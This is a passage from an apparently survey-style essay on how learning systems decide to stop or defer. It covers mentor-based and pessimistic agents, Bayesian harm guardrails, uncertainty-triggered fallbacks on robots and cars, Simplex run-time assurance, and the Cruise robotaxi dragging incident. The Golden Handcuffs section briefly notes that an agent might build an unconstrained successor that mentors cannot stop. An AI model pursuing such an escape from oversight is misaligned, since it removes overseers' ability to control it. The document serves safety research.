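They tested it on a guessing game. The environment picks a number from 0 to 9 and shows one number per step, which is correct except in a fixed share of misleading observations. A correct guess earns 30 points, minus one for each step of waiting. A wrong guess, or no guess in 30 steps, loses 30 points. They compared it with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier observations and was given "wait" as an eleventh action. The table gives average rewards after 50,000 training games. The first row is a near-optimal estimate from simulation, and the last follows from the scoring rules.

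| Share of misleading observations | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator, best fixed threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 25 | 18.4 | −8.2 |
| Accumulator, learned threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 17.4 | −13.7 |
| Accumulator, learned threshold and evidence | 29.7 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | −25.2 |
| Recurrent network with a "wait" action | 30 | 26.9 | 7.5 | −23 | −30 |
| Always guessing the first number shown | 30 | 18 | 6 | −6 | −18 |

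The accumulator did far better than the recurrent network when observations were unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that learning to wait is hard for an ordinary network because it must choose "wait" many times and then suddenly switch to another action on the same kind of input. But the recurrent network is a weak comparison, because with 60 per cent of observations misleading, it did much worse than guessing the first number shown. It was also trained with a much stronger reward for varied actions than the accumulator was, which may have contributed to its poor results.

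As with softmax, the accumulator's confidence depends only on differences between the totals, so at the evenly split junction it would wait for as long as the evidence stayed balanced. It also assumes that each observation is new information. Suppose the network's output in the underpass favours "keep lane" by 0.5 on every frame, for no good reason. One frame gives a confidence of 0.35. After seven nearly identical frames, the lead is 3.5, the confidence is 0.92, and a policy with a threshold of 0.9 drives into the water after 0.7 seconds.

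### Asking a mentor

In these theories, a mentor is a person or a trusted policy that can choose an action when the system asks. Plaut illustrates the need for one with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The system can't find out which is which without trying one, and by then the choice is permanent.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the system's score is the product of those chances. A 0.999 chance at each of 1,000 steps gives a score of 0.37. As the number of steps grows, both the system's total shortfall from the mentor's score and the share of steps on which it asks for help should approach zero. Most learning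 theory requires only a small average loss per step, which still allows many serious mistakes.

Their first theorem shows that, in general, a system that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Another theorem gives an algorithm that achieves both aims under two main conditions.

The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard theory, where no mistake is catastrophic. The mentor's actions must also transfer between similar inputs, an assumption called local generalisation:

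loss of safety from using the mentor's action for x′ at input x ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. A system that has already asked about a very similar scene can therefore reuse the answer at little risk, and one that is far from every earlier question should ask again. The algorithm never observes how close it came to disaster, and it doesn't need to know L.

This resembles a density or distance method more than a vacuity threshold. Plaut acknowledges that exact distances between situations are unrealistic. If the features of the flooded underpass nearly match those of a dry one, the distance is tiny even though the safe actions differ. The inequality then holds only with a very large L, so the guarantee means little in practice.

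*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to environments where the system's actions permanently affect what happens next. In these environments, the algorithm's average reward approaches the mentor's and its requests for help become rare, without any resets.

Plaut also describes a 2026 result with Liaw for systems that have no mentor. At each step the system either follows its policy or abstains, which gives a reward of zero. Following the policy is beneficial in familiar situations but could be very harmful in unfamiliar ones. Their algorithm starts near the training data and tries the policy in situations slightly further out, up to a distance that depends on how long it will run. It abstains beyond that distance, and also in nearer regions where the policy has done badly. Its average reward approaches that of the best possible choices,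 provided that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and rewards change gradually with distance. The guarantee would fail if rewards dropped suddenly just past the familiar region.

### Pessimism about the world

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) plans for the worst case across whole models of the world. It assigns a probability to each model and updates it as observations arrive. It then collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case reward across them.

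Suppose the agent has three models of the underpass, and stopping has a reward of 0.5 in all of them.

| Model | Probability | Reward for driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow water | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Deep water | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Collapsed road | 0.03 | 0 |

The expected reward for driving on is 0.82, so an ordinary agent drives on. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models, finds a worst case of 0.1 and stops. With β = 0.8, it considers only the shallow-water model and drives on.

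Such an agent might never try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor, especially when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than the agent's own worst-case estimate. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that designers can choose the set of models and β so that, with probability as close to one as they like, the agent is never the first to cause a given kind of event, although the mentor might still cause it. The designers don't need to specify the event precisely, but its complexity must fall within a limit they have set.

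The theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also ignore limits on computation, since calculating these probabilities for a rich set of models is generally intractable.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get caution without a worst case over models, and contrast their approach with economic theories that maximise the worst-case expected utility over several priors. Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for a very bad reward of −L, while the true rewards are always between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. This gives a different answer to the objection to caution about ambiguity, because someone who maximises expected utility will also avoid the unfamiliar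 if they think it could be disastrous.

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L for ever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 999, a q of 0.002 is enough for a mentor to take over. Mentors also take control at random so that the agent can learn from them. The probability of this falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step one million.

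Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor on nearly all steps. They also prove that the agent's own policy is never the first to cause an event if L is large enough for that event. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, and their limit on the expected number of safety takeovers rises in proportion to L. Ten extra bits therefore raise both the required L and the limit on takeovers about 1,000-fold.

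The agent is not computable, and its prior must include the true environment. The guarantee also depends on the mentors, who must never cause the event themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it. It might also create a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

None of these theorems covers a car that stops when vacuity exceeds 0.5. An evidential network outputs one Dirichlet over actions and has no set of world models from which to take the worst case. Its vacuity is also not guaranteed to rise when relevant data are scarce.

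### A cautious guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the worst-case idea to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks any proposed action whose estimated chance of harm is too high. The estimate is the highest chance of harm under any of a set of plausible theories about the world.

The guardrail forms the set by ranking the theories by their current probability and keeping each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is below δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set's highest estimate of harm does not fall below the true chance of harm at any step. This holds even if the observations are not independent. If they are independent and come from a fixed source, then with enough data a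 single theory is enough, the one with the largest product of its probability and its estimate of harm. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data required.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward patterns. A reward above a set limit causes an explosion, which ends the game. Otherwise the game lasts up to 25 steps. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. In between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used the mean chance of harm, sometimes doing better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both.

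This is weak support for choosing the cautious rule over the mean. The game's starting probabilities are equal, so a 95 per cent guarantee needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At values that low, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The mean rule also had an unusual advantage, because the true pattern was always among the 1,024 that the agent considered, while a car in an unfamiliar scene may have no correct theory to consider.

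Even a guardrail that used the true chance of harm allowed many explosions when its limit was 10 per cent per action. A 10 per cent chance at each of 25 steps gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the total below 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.2 per cent per step, and longer tasks would need a lower limit.

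## How well do controllers that act on an evidence signal perform?

Controllers that switch to a fallback when they lack evidence have fewer accidents than controllers that always act, in the few experiments that compare them. The most detailed test of an evidential network is Shithil and Liu's robot-arm experiment. Unsafe events fell by about half when the rule for intervening used epistemic uncertainty as well as predicted risk. Uncertainty did poorly as the only trigger, and the experiment did not include an ensemble in the same control loop. No experiment has tested whether a Dirichlet output over actions makes a controller safer than softmax does.

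### Braking when an ensemble disagrees

Most of the early controllers use Q-learning. For each action, a network estimates a Q-value, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Like softmax, this produces an action in every scene, familiar or not.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten such networks to drive a simulated lorry on a three-lane motorway. Each network's estimate is the sum of a trained part and a random part that never changes. In familiar scenes, the trained part learns to compensate for the random part. Nothing ensures this in unfamiliar scenes, so the ten estimates tend to drift apart. For each action, the controller computes

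c = standard deviation of the ten Q-values / mean of the ten Q-values

The lorry takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those whose c is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes hard. The lorry can therefore reject an unfamiliar lane change and choose a familiar alternative without stopping.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the same method to simulated junctions. In ordinary test drives, c for the chosen action averaged about 0.04, and its 99th percentile was 0.15, so they set the threshold at 0.2. The fallback was to give way, braking harder than the car normally did. They report that this prevented all collisions in scenes like those in training and most collisions in unfamiliar ones.

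Some of that safety may come from avoiding risky actions rather than from detecting missing evidence. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Suppose the ten Q-values have a standard deviation of 0.05 for each of two actions, with a mean of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Then c is 0.06 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. The rule would reject the second action because its expected return is low, although the networks' Q-values vary no more for it than for the first.

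### Q-learning with Posterior Networks

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, used a single evidential network instead of an ensemble. They adapted Posterior Networks, which compute evidence from the density of training data near the input. The network outputs a Q-value and an amount of evidence n for each action, then combines them with a prior:

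final estimate = (prior estimate + n × network's estimate) / (1 + n)

The prior counts as one observation, with a mean of zero and a very large variance. The final estimate is almost entirely the network's when n = 99 and entirely the prior's when n = 0. The output is a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which evidential regression uses in place of the Dirichlet.

Their theorem states that the evidence approaches zero as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. Far enough from the data, a ReLU network follows a single linear formula, which is also why softmax becomes overconfident there. If the rows of that formula's matrix are independent, the features grow without limit, and a sufficiently smooth density must approach zero that far from the training features. Like the softmax result, this theorem concerns magnified inputs, so it does not cover the flooded underpass.

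Charpentier and colleagues compared this agent with three others on small simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. One used dropout, another used an ensemble of 80 networks, and the third used deep kernel learning, which measures how close an input's features are to a set of learned reference points. All four learned at a similar speed, but only the Posterior Network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training.

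Charpentier and colleagues replaced the agents' observations with random noise. The Posterior Network and deep kernel learning detected the change very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. On images, however, ensembles have done much better than Posterior Networks. Density may be easier to estimate in the pole task because it has only four input numbers. Pure noise is also a crude test of whether an agent can detect unfamiliar states, and the ensemble lacked the fixed random parts that Hoel and colleagues used. None of these agents had a fallback, so the experiment measured detection but not whether it prevents failures.

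### Using uncertainty to explore

An agent that is still learning in a simulator may benefit from trying uncertain actions, because they might be better than their estimated values suggest. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) uses evidential Q-learning to explore in this way. The agent adds random noise to each action's estimated value, with more noise where epistemic uncertainty is higher, and takes the action with the highest result. During training, the method also calibrates the range of values that the network predicts.

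Stutts and colleagues ran the evidential agent 25 times on each of five miniature Atari games and compared it with UA-DQN, which estimates uncertainty using two auxiliary networks. The evidential agent's best score in a single episode was higher in four games, usually about twice as high, and slightly lower in Freeway (65 compared with 69). A single best episode is a noisy measure, but they also found that the evidential agent learned faster.

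These results suggest that evidential Q-learning can work well enough to guide exploration, although high game scores don't establish that the amount of evidence is right. *Some Supervision Required* (Tai, Terry and colleagues, 2022) argues, in contrast, that evidential regression does not extend to reinforcement learning because the data keep changing as the agent learns. In Q-learning the training targets change too, because they include the network's own estimates of future reward. Tai and colleagues used other measures of uncertainty to decide when their agent should follow a more experienced policy. The agent had this help only during training, so it is not a fallback for a deployed system.

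### How SEVI decides when to intervene

Shithil and Liu built SEVI, a system for robots that learn by trial and error on real hardware, where a bad movement can break something. A task policy proposes each movement, and a separate network, the safety critic, evaluates it. If the movement fails the critic's test, a recovery policy takes over.

The critic predicts the risk that the movement will lead to a safety violation, either immediately or later. Its training target at each step is

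- 1, if a violation happens at that step
- 0.99 × the predicted risk at the next step, otherwise

This spreads risk backwards from a failure to the movements that led to it. Ten steps before a violation that is certain to happen, the target is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

SEVI's critic outputs a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over the log-odds of the risk, ln[risk / (1 − risk)]. This is the regression counterpart of the Dirichlet, not a Dirichlet over actions. The critic's epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the mean log-odds, and the training loss penalises evidence when a prediction is far from its target. Because this is evidential regression, the size of the variance depends on training choices as well as the data.

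For the USB task, the recovery policy takes over if

predicted risk ≥ 0.65 or epistemic variance ≥ 0.45

The second condition applies however low the predicted risk is. For example, if the critic predicts a risk of 2 per cent with a variance of 0.45, the recovery policy takes over, even though one standard deviation either side of that prediction covers risks from about 1 to 4 per cent, far below the risk threshold. This makes sense only if the designers distrust the critic's whole output in unfamiliar situations, including its estimate of the likely range.

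Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy in advance, rewarding movements that the critic rates as low-risk and keeping the policy close to the recorded human recoveries. The task policy regains control as soon as it outputs a movement that passes both tests. There is no separate, lower threshold for returning control, and the arm may switch repeatedly between the two policies early in training.

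### Results on the robot arm

In the USB task, the arm has to pick up a connector and plug it in without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. Shithil and Liu trained each controller in three separate three-hour sessions on the real robot and tested the final policy 50 times after each session. The table gives averages over the three sessions.

| Controller | Unsafe events per training session | Final success |
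|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 56 | 71% |
| No intervention, but a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Ordinary critic, risk only | 35 | 68% |
| Evidential critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| Evidential critic, risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The last three controllers used the same recovery policy. With risk as the only trigger, the evidential critic did about as well as an ordinary critic that outputs a single number. Performance improved when uncertainty could also trigger recovery. In two simulated tasks, adding this trigger reduced unsafe events by 34 per cent when the robot pulled a block from a stack and by 14 per cent when it moved a nut onto a peg.

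Shithil and Liu also tested uncertainty as the only trigger. Over the three tasks together, using both triggers led to 31.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than using uncertainty alone. Combined with their event counts, this implies the following totals:

| Trigger | Unsafe events, three tasks together | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 776 | – |
| Uncertainty only | about 695 | 10% |
| Risk only | 626 | 19% |
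| Risk or uncertainty | 479 | 38% |

Most of these events come from the simulated tasks, so the totals are weak evidence about the real robot. They still suggest that a controller that stopped only for missing evidence would prevent few failures. Many dangerous movements are familiar, and the critic can recognise them from recorded failures.

The experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from using uncertainty. For any proposed movement, adding a second trigger can only make intervention more likely. Lowering the risk threshold would do the same and might have prevented some of the same unsafe events. Shithil and Liu raised and lowered both thresholds by 20 per cent, but they report the effect on success, not on unsafe events.

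### Prediction in changed conditions

The ensemble appears only in a separate test of how well each critic predicts unsafe runs. For the real robot, Shithil and Liu changed the conditions by adding distracting objects and rearranging cables. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs the critic flags and the share of safe runs it does not flag, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

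| Task, changed conditions | Ordinary critic | Dropout | Ensemble of five | Evidential critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 66 | 69 | 74 | 80 |
| Nut | 49 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| USB | 58 | 58 | 64 | 74 |

The evidential critic was the most accurate on all three tasks, but on the USB task it still missed 43 per cent of unsafe runs. It let 91 per cent of safe runs pass, compared with 64 per cent for the version that used only predicted risk. Adding uncertainty as a second trigger cannot reduce the number of alarms, so the two versions must also have differed in some other way, such as their risk thresholds. The gain in accuracy therefore cannot be attributed to uncertainty alone.

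The evidential critic's speed was not a decisive advantage either. On the block task, it took 1 millisecond per decision and the ensemble took 7, but the robot acted only every 20 milliseconds, so it had time for both. The real arm also had time for both.

Shithil and Liu also tested whether the critic's uncertainty falls with more training data. They recorded 200 runs in which the arm got stuck between ports on the circuit board. They trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of these runs, three times each, and tested them on 50 new runs of the same kind. Uncertainty was highest with 20 training runs and lowest with 200.

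This result is better than the theory of evidential losses suggests. But the test covers one small part of one task and checks only the direction of the change. If the critic's variance reflected the amount of relevant data, ten times as many runs should cut it to roughly a tenth. The penalty on evidence may also explain the fall in variance, since a critic trained on few runs probably misses its targets more often.

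### Thresholds and failure data

SEVI needs examples of failure. People marked the moment of failure in the robot recordings used to train the critic, and Shithil and Liu set the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. A laboratory can jam a USB connector many times, but a car maker can't collect crashes in the same way. Each controller also had only three training sessions, and the system has no formal guarantee against violations.

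*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a more direct way to set a threshold from bad outcomes, for a controller of an electricity network:

1. Run the learned policy and a better reference policy from a set of held-out states.
2. Mark a state as critical if the learned policy does much worse there, either in reward or in keeping within the network's limits.
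3. Choose the share of critical states that the threshold may miss, such as 5 per cent.
4. Set the threshold at that percentile of the critical states' uncertainty.

With 200 critical states, the threshold would be about the tenth-lowest uncertainty among them. This limits missed cases, whereas the conformal threshold for vacuity limited false alarms. If uncertainty doesn't separate critical states well from ordinary ones, the threshold will be low and the fallback will run most of the time. That may be acceptable here, because the fallback is an optimiser that calculates a low-cost action within the network's modelled limits. It doesn't depend on learned behaviour, although its model of the network could be wrong.

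### Uncertainty scores for general-purpose robots

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many output continuous movements, so they have no softmax over a short list of actions. Two studies from 2026 compare ways to measure these models' uncertainty, but neither tests an evidential network.

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make four copies of a trained model, each with small random changes to its weights. They run the original and the copies on each observation and measure how much the proposed movements differ. Only the original controls the robot. The method works like an ensemble but needs no extra training, though it still takes several forward passes per observation.

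They compared five scores on 6,000 simulated runs after moving objects or changing the objects' appearance or the surroundings. They also tested a real arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box, but gave it a black cup instead. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Score | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between altered copies | 87 | 86 |
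| Entropy of sampled hand positions | 84 | 72 |
| Variation between sampled movements | 81 | 80 |
| Feature novelty (random network distillation) | 74 | 95 |
| Distance from familiar feature clusters | 63 | 82 |

Random network distillation trains a small network to imitate a fixed random one on features from successful runs. Its imitation error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar features, ranked fourth among the scores in simulation and first on the real robot. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely associated with failure when the robot has only one task. The real test contained just 20 failures, so the order could easily change with more data. Even in simulation the top two scores were close, with altered copies and entropy each beating the other in six of the twelve test suites.

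All the real-robot scores came from recorded runs, so no alarm stopped the arm. When the altered copies detected a failure, the alarm came about halfway through the run on average. It is unknown whether a person or a fallback could have prevented those failures in the remaining time.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, score a scene by how far its features are from those of the training demonstrations. As in a Posterior Network, the score depends on how well the data cover the features. It is close to one when no demonstration is similar, and it falls once engineers add a similar one. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of computing with the faster of their two versions, and 38.8 minutes with a leading score based on disagreement between two policies.

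The experiment tested whether each score could be used to decide, before the robot started, which situations to hand to a stronger policy. The table gives the resulting gain in success on a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and choosing with perfect hindsight scores 1.

| Score | Across all tasks | Within each task |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from demonstrations, better version | 0.51 | 0.11 |
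| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Number of demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | 0 |

Across tasks, the number of demonstrations did as well as any uncertainty score. At the start, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations, and the policy nearly always failed at them. A score could therefore do well by recognising those tasks, without identifying which situations within a task were risky. Recognising them is still useful in a new environment, where nobody can look up the count. The distance score also helped choose new demonstrations. After 75 requests, success was 66 per cent with the faster version of the score and 55 per cent with random choices.

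Within each task, much of the variation in success was noise. After additional training, 44 per cent of the total variation in success, including differences between tasks, came from differences between repeated runs of the same starting situation, which no score computed in advance could predict. Lasting differences between situations within a task accounted for only 20 to 25 per cent. Keller and colleagues then made the situations differ more, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. The better distance score rose to 0.46 within each task, and policy disagreement rose to 0.40. But the stronger policy had trained on these kinds of changes, so it was well prepared for them.

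The robot didn't always need help in unfamiliar scenes. Mild image noise raised the uncertainty of the wrist camera's features but did not reduce success. When something partly hid the target object, the stronger policy succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the original. Handing over control in those cases would therefore have made the robot perform worse, even with a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes.

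### Dirichlet and softmax in the same control loop

A limited search found no study that compares how often otherwise identical policies fail when one has a Dirichlet output over actions, the other has a softmax output, and both are connected to the same fallback. SEVI measures the evidence for a risk prediction, and the agent built by Charpentier and colleagues measures the evidence for a Q-value. Both use the normal-inverse-gamma distribution.

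*A Prescriptive Dirichlet Power Allocation Policy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a Dirichlet policy with a softmax-based one for allocation problems, where each action is a set of shares that add up to one. The Dirichlet policy draws those shares from a Dirichlet distribution, so a high concentration means that it chooses nearly the same shares each time, not that it has a lot of evidence. In a small test of fitting four target shares, the Dirichlet policy did twice as well as the softmax policy at one learning rate and also worked at a higher one, where the softmax policy failed. This result supports using a Dirichlet policy for allocation, but it is not relevant to deciding when to stop.

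Other researchers have taken the signal from an ordinary policy. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) treats a state as unfamiliar when the policy's action probabilities are close to equal, assuming that training concentrates probability on fewer actions in familiar states. That assumption fails at the evenly split junction. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the energy score instead.

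The CoinRun experiments come closest to comparing Dirichlet and softmax outputs in a policy that chooses among a few actions. In these experiments, asking for help when the top softmax probability was low worked better than relying on an ensemble, but the comparison did not include an evidential network. The direct comparisons relevant to such a policy therefore come from single predictions, such as classifying images or spoken words.

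## When is stopping itself dangerous?

Stopping is dangerous if the system can't rest safely where it stops, if it begins stopping too late, if people nearby can't work around it, or if nobody can get it moving again. A policy that stops when it lacks evidence therefore needs a fallback that suits the situation, and must switch to it early enough for it to succeed. One driverless car badly injured a pedestrian by moving again after it had stopped, and many others have blocked streets by staying where they stopped. A whole fleet stopping for the same reason can also overwhelm the people whose job is to help.

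### Four conditions for a safe halt

The table applies these four conditions to different systems.

| | Can it rest there? | Can it stop in time? | Can others cope? | Can it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm holding a load | Yes, if its brakes and gripper hold without power | Usually | Yes, unless it has trapped someone | Yes, once a technician has checked it |
| Car in a motorway lane | Only while other drivers avoid it | Depends on speed and grip | Poorly | Perhaps, with remote help |
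| Aircraft in flight | No | Only by landing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Software agent changing a database | Yes, if the database can undo unfinished work | Yes | Not if it leaves records locked | Only if a log shows which steps it finished |

Whether the robot arm can stop safely depends on its hardware. A suction gripper that loses power drops its load, and an arm that freezes while pressing someone against a table keeps pressing.

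An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed roll and pull-up, after which the aircraft is still flying and still needs a pilot.

Suppose a software agent is moving £100 between two accounts. It subtracts the money from the first account, becomes uncertain and halts. If it grouped both steps into one transaction, which a database applies completely or not at all, the database can restore the original balance. If it saved the first step separately, £100 is missing from the accounts. Even with a transaction, the halted agent may keep both accounts locked, so other programs have to wait to use them.

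### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the halted state is usually called a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. As first adopted, the regulation requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and to warn other road users. The car should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², unless it has a severe failure.

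A stop can reduce the risk of a crash and still be very risky. Stanford CIS (2022), a research centre at Stanford Law School, distinguishes the condition a driving system can reach from the one it should reach. If a software fault means a car can only stop in its lane, then stopping there is the condition it can reach, even if the same car with a working system could have reached the hard shoulder. The standard definition of a minimal risk condition corresponds to what the system can reach, so a worse system can meet it with a riskier stop.

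Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare the places where a car might stop. A motorway lane is usually unsafe because other traffic approaches so fast. The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place on a motorway. A stop in a city lane is less critical because speeds are lower. This ranking is a judgement, not based on crash data. The danger also grows the longer the car stays there. If 1,800 vehicles an hour use a motorway lane, 300 drivers have to avoid a car that stops in it for ten minutes.

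Moving the car after it has stopped can make things worse. The remote operator's connection might drop halfway, a faulty car might swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect the car to stay still might not react in time. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. They suggest keeping automated cars off roads where the only possible stop would be too dangerous, even if the cars can normally drive there.

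The rules also differ on who may restart the car. The European Commission lets the car restart itself once it has checked that the cause of the stop is gone, while the international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to restart it, according to Kröger and Brettin.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not how or where. The car could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after the next exit or in a parking space. The engineering body SAE pointed out in its April proposal, *ADS* (2026), that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a completed stop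 in an unsafe place. Official counts of failed stops could therefore miss these unsafe stops, which matter most here.

### Choosing where to stop before the evidence runs out

The simplest fallbacks in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) are a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Pulling onto the shoulder is often safer, but the car then has to find a gap and check that the shoulder is clear. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the system analyses its surroundings. This is a problem for a stop rule based on evidence, because the car needs reliable perception to choose a stopping place when its perception seems unreliable.

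The car can avoid some of this difficulty by repeatedly choosing a place to stop and a path to it while it is still on a familiar road. If vacuity suddenly rises, it can follow the latest plan. The plan may become outdated within seconds, so the car still needs a basic way to detect obstacles along the path.

### Switching while the backup can still succeed

Run-time assurance adds a monitor and a backup controller to a system whose main controller is too complex to verify. In the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control from the main controller to a simple, verified backup when the system approaches an unsafe state. If the backup works from every state in which the monitor switches to it, the system stays safe whatever the main controller outputs.

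The states from which the backup can still succeed form its recoverable region. For a car that needs to brake before a flood, the distance required is

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the car waits 0.2 seconds for three high vacuity readings and then slows by 4 metres per second each second.

| Speed | Distance on a dry road | Distance if water halves the deceleration |
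|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 27 m |
| 20 m/s | 54 m | 104 m |
| 30 m/s | 119 m | 231 m |

If the flood first comes into view 100 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 metres a second can't stop in time with this fallback, even on a dry road with a detector that recognises every flood. To stay out of the water, the car would have to drive more slowly, brake harder or detect the flood from further away.

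Vacuity doesn't measure this margin. It could become high only after the last point at which braking would work. Engineers therefore need to check separately whether the backup can still succeed, and to switch to it while it can. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes a similar point about Simplex designs in general: safe switching depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable region. A quick, rough estimate of this region saves computing time but needs a wide safety margin, so the backup takes over more often than necessary.

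Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the requirement to verify the backup in advance. Their system checks the backup's plan at each step instead:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The system predicts what would happen if it took that action and then followed the backup's plan.
3. If the predicted path is safe and ends in a state where the system can remain safe, it takes the action and saves the plan.
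4. If not, it follows the last plan that passed.

The backup can therefore be a neural network. Mehmood and colleagues proved the design safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. However, the design depends on correct predictions, and engineers understand how an aircraft moves much better than how a car will behave in floodwater of unknown depth.

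### Fallbacks that are also learned

Without such a check, a learned fallback may fail in the same scenes as the policy it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies and even separately built versions of a system can share design faults, and that such faults are common in learned components. Using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap in faults.

A low average failure rate can hide frequent failures in the scenes that trigger a fallback. Suppose a learned fallback would fail in 1 per cent of all scenes, and the stop rule triggers it in the least familiar 2 per cent. If all its failures are among those scenes, it fails half the times it is triggered. SEVI's learned recovery policy could have this weakness. Engineers should test a fallback on the scenes that trigger it, including the positions and speeds at which it would take control.

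A simple fallback can still depend on the main policy. If emergency braking uses the main policy's estimate of where the road is, an error in that estimate affects both. A separate radar that detects nearby obstacles would be less likely to fail at the same time.

### The Cruise pull-over

The real incidents that follow all involve driverless taxis. Because none of the accounts mentions an evidential network, the incidents are evidence about fallbacks but not about vacuity.

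On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from investigators' reports:

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car stops |
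| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes it begin to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

A Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which made the car try to pull out of traffic. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would stay where it was in the same situation.

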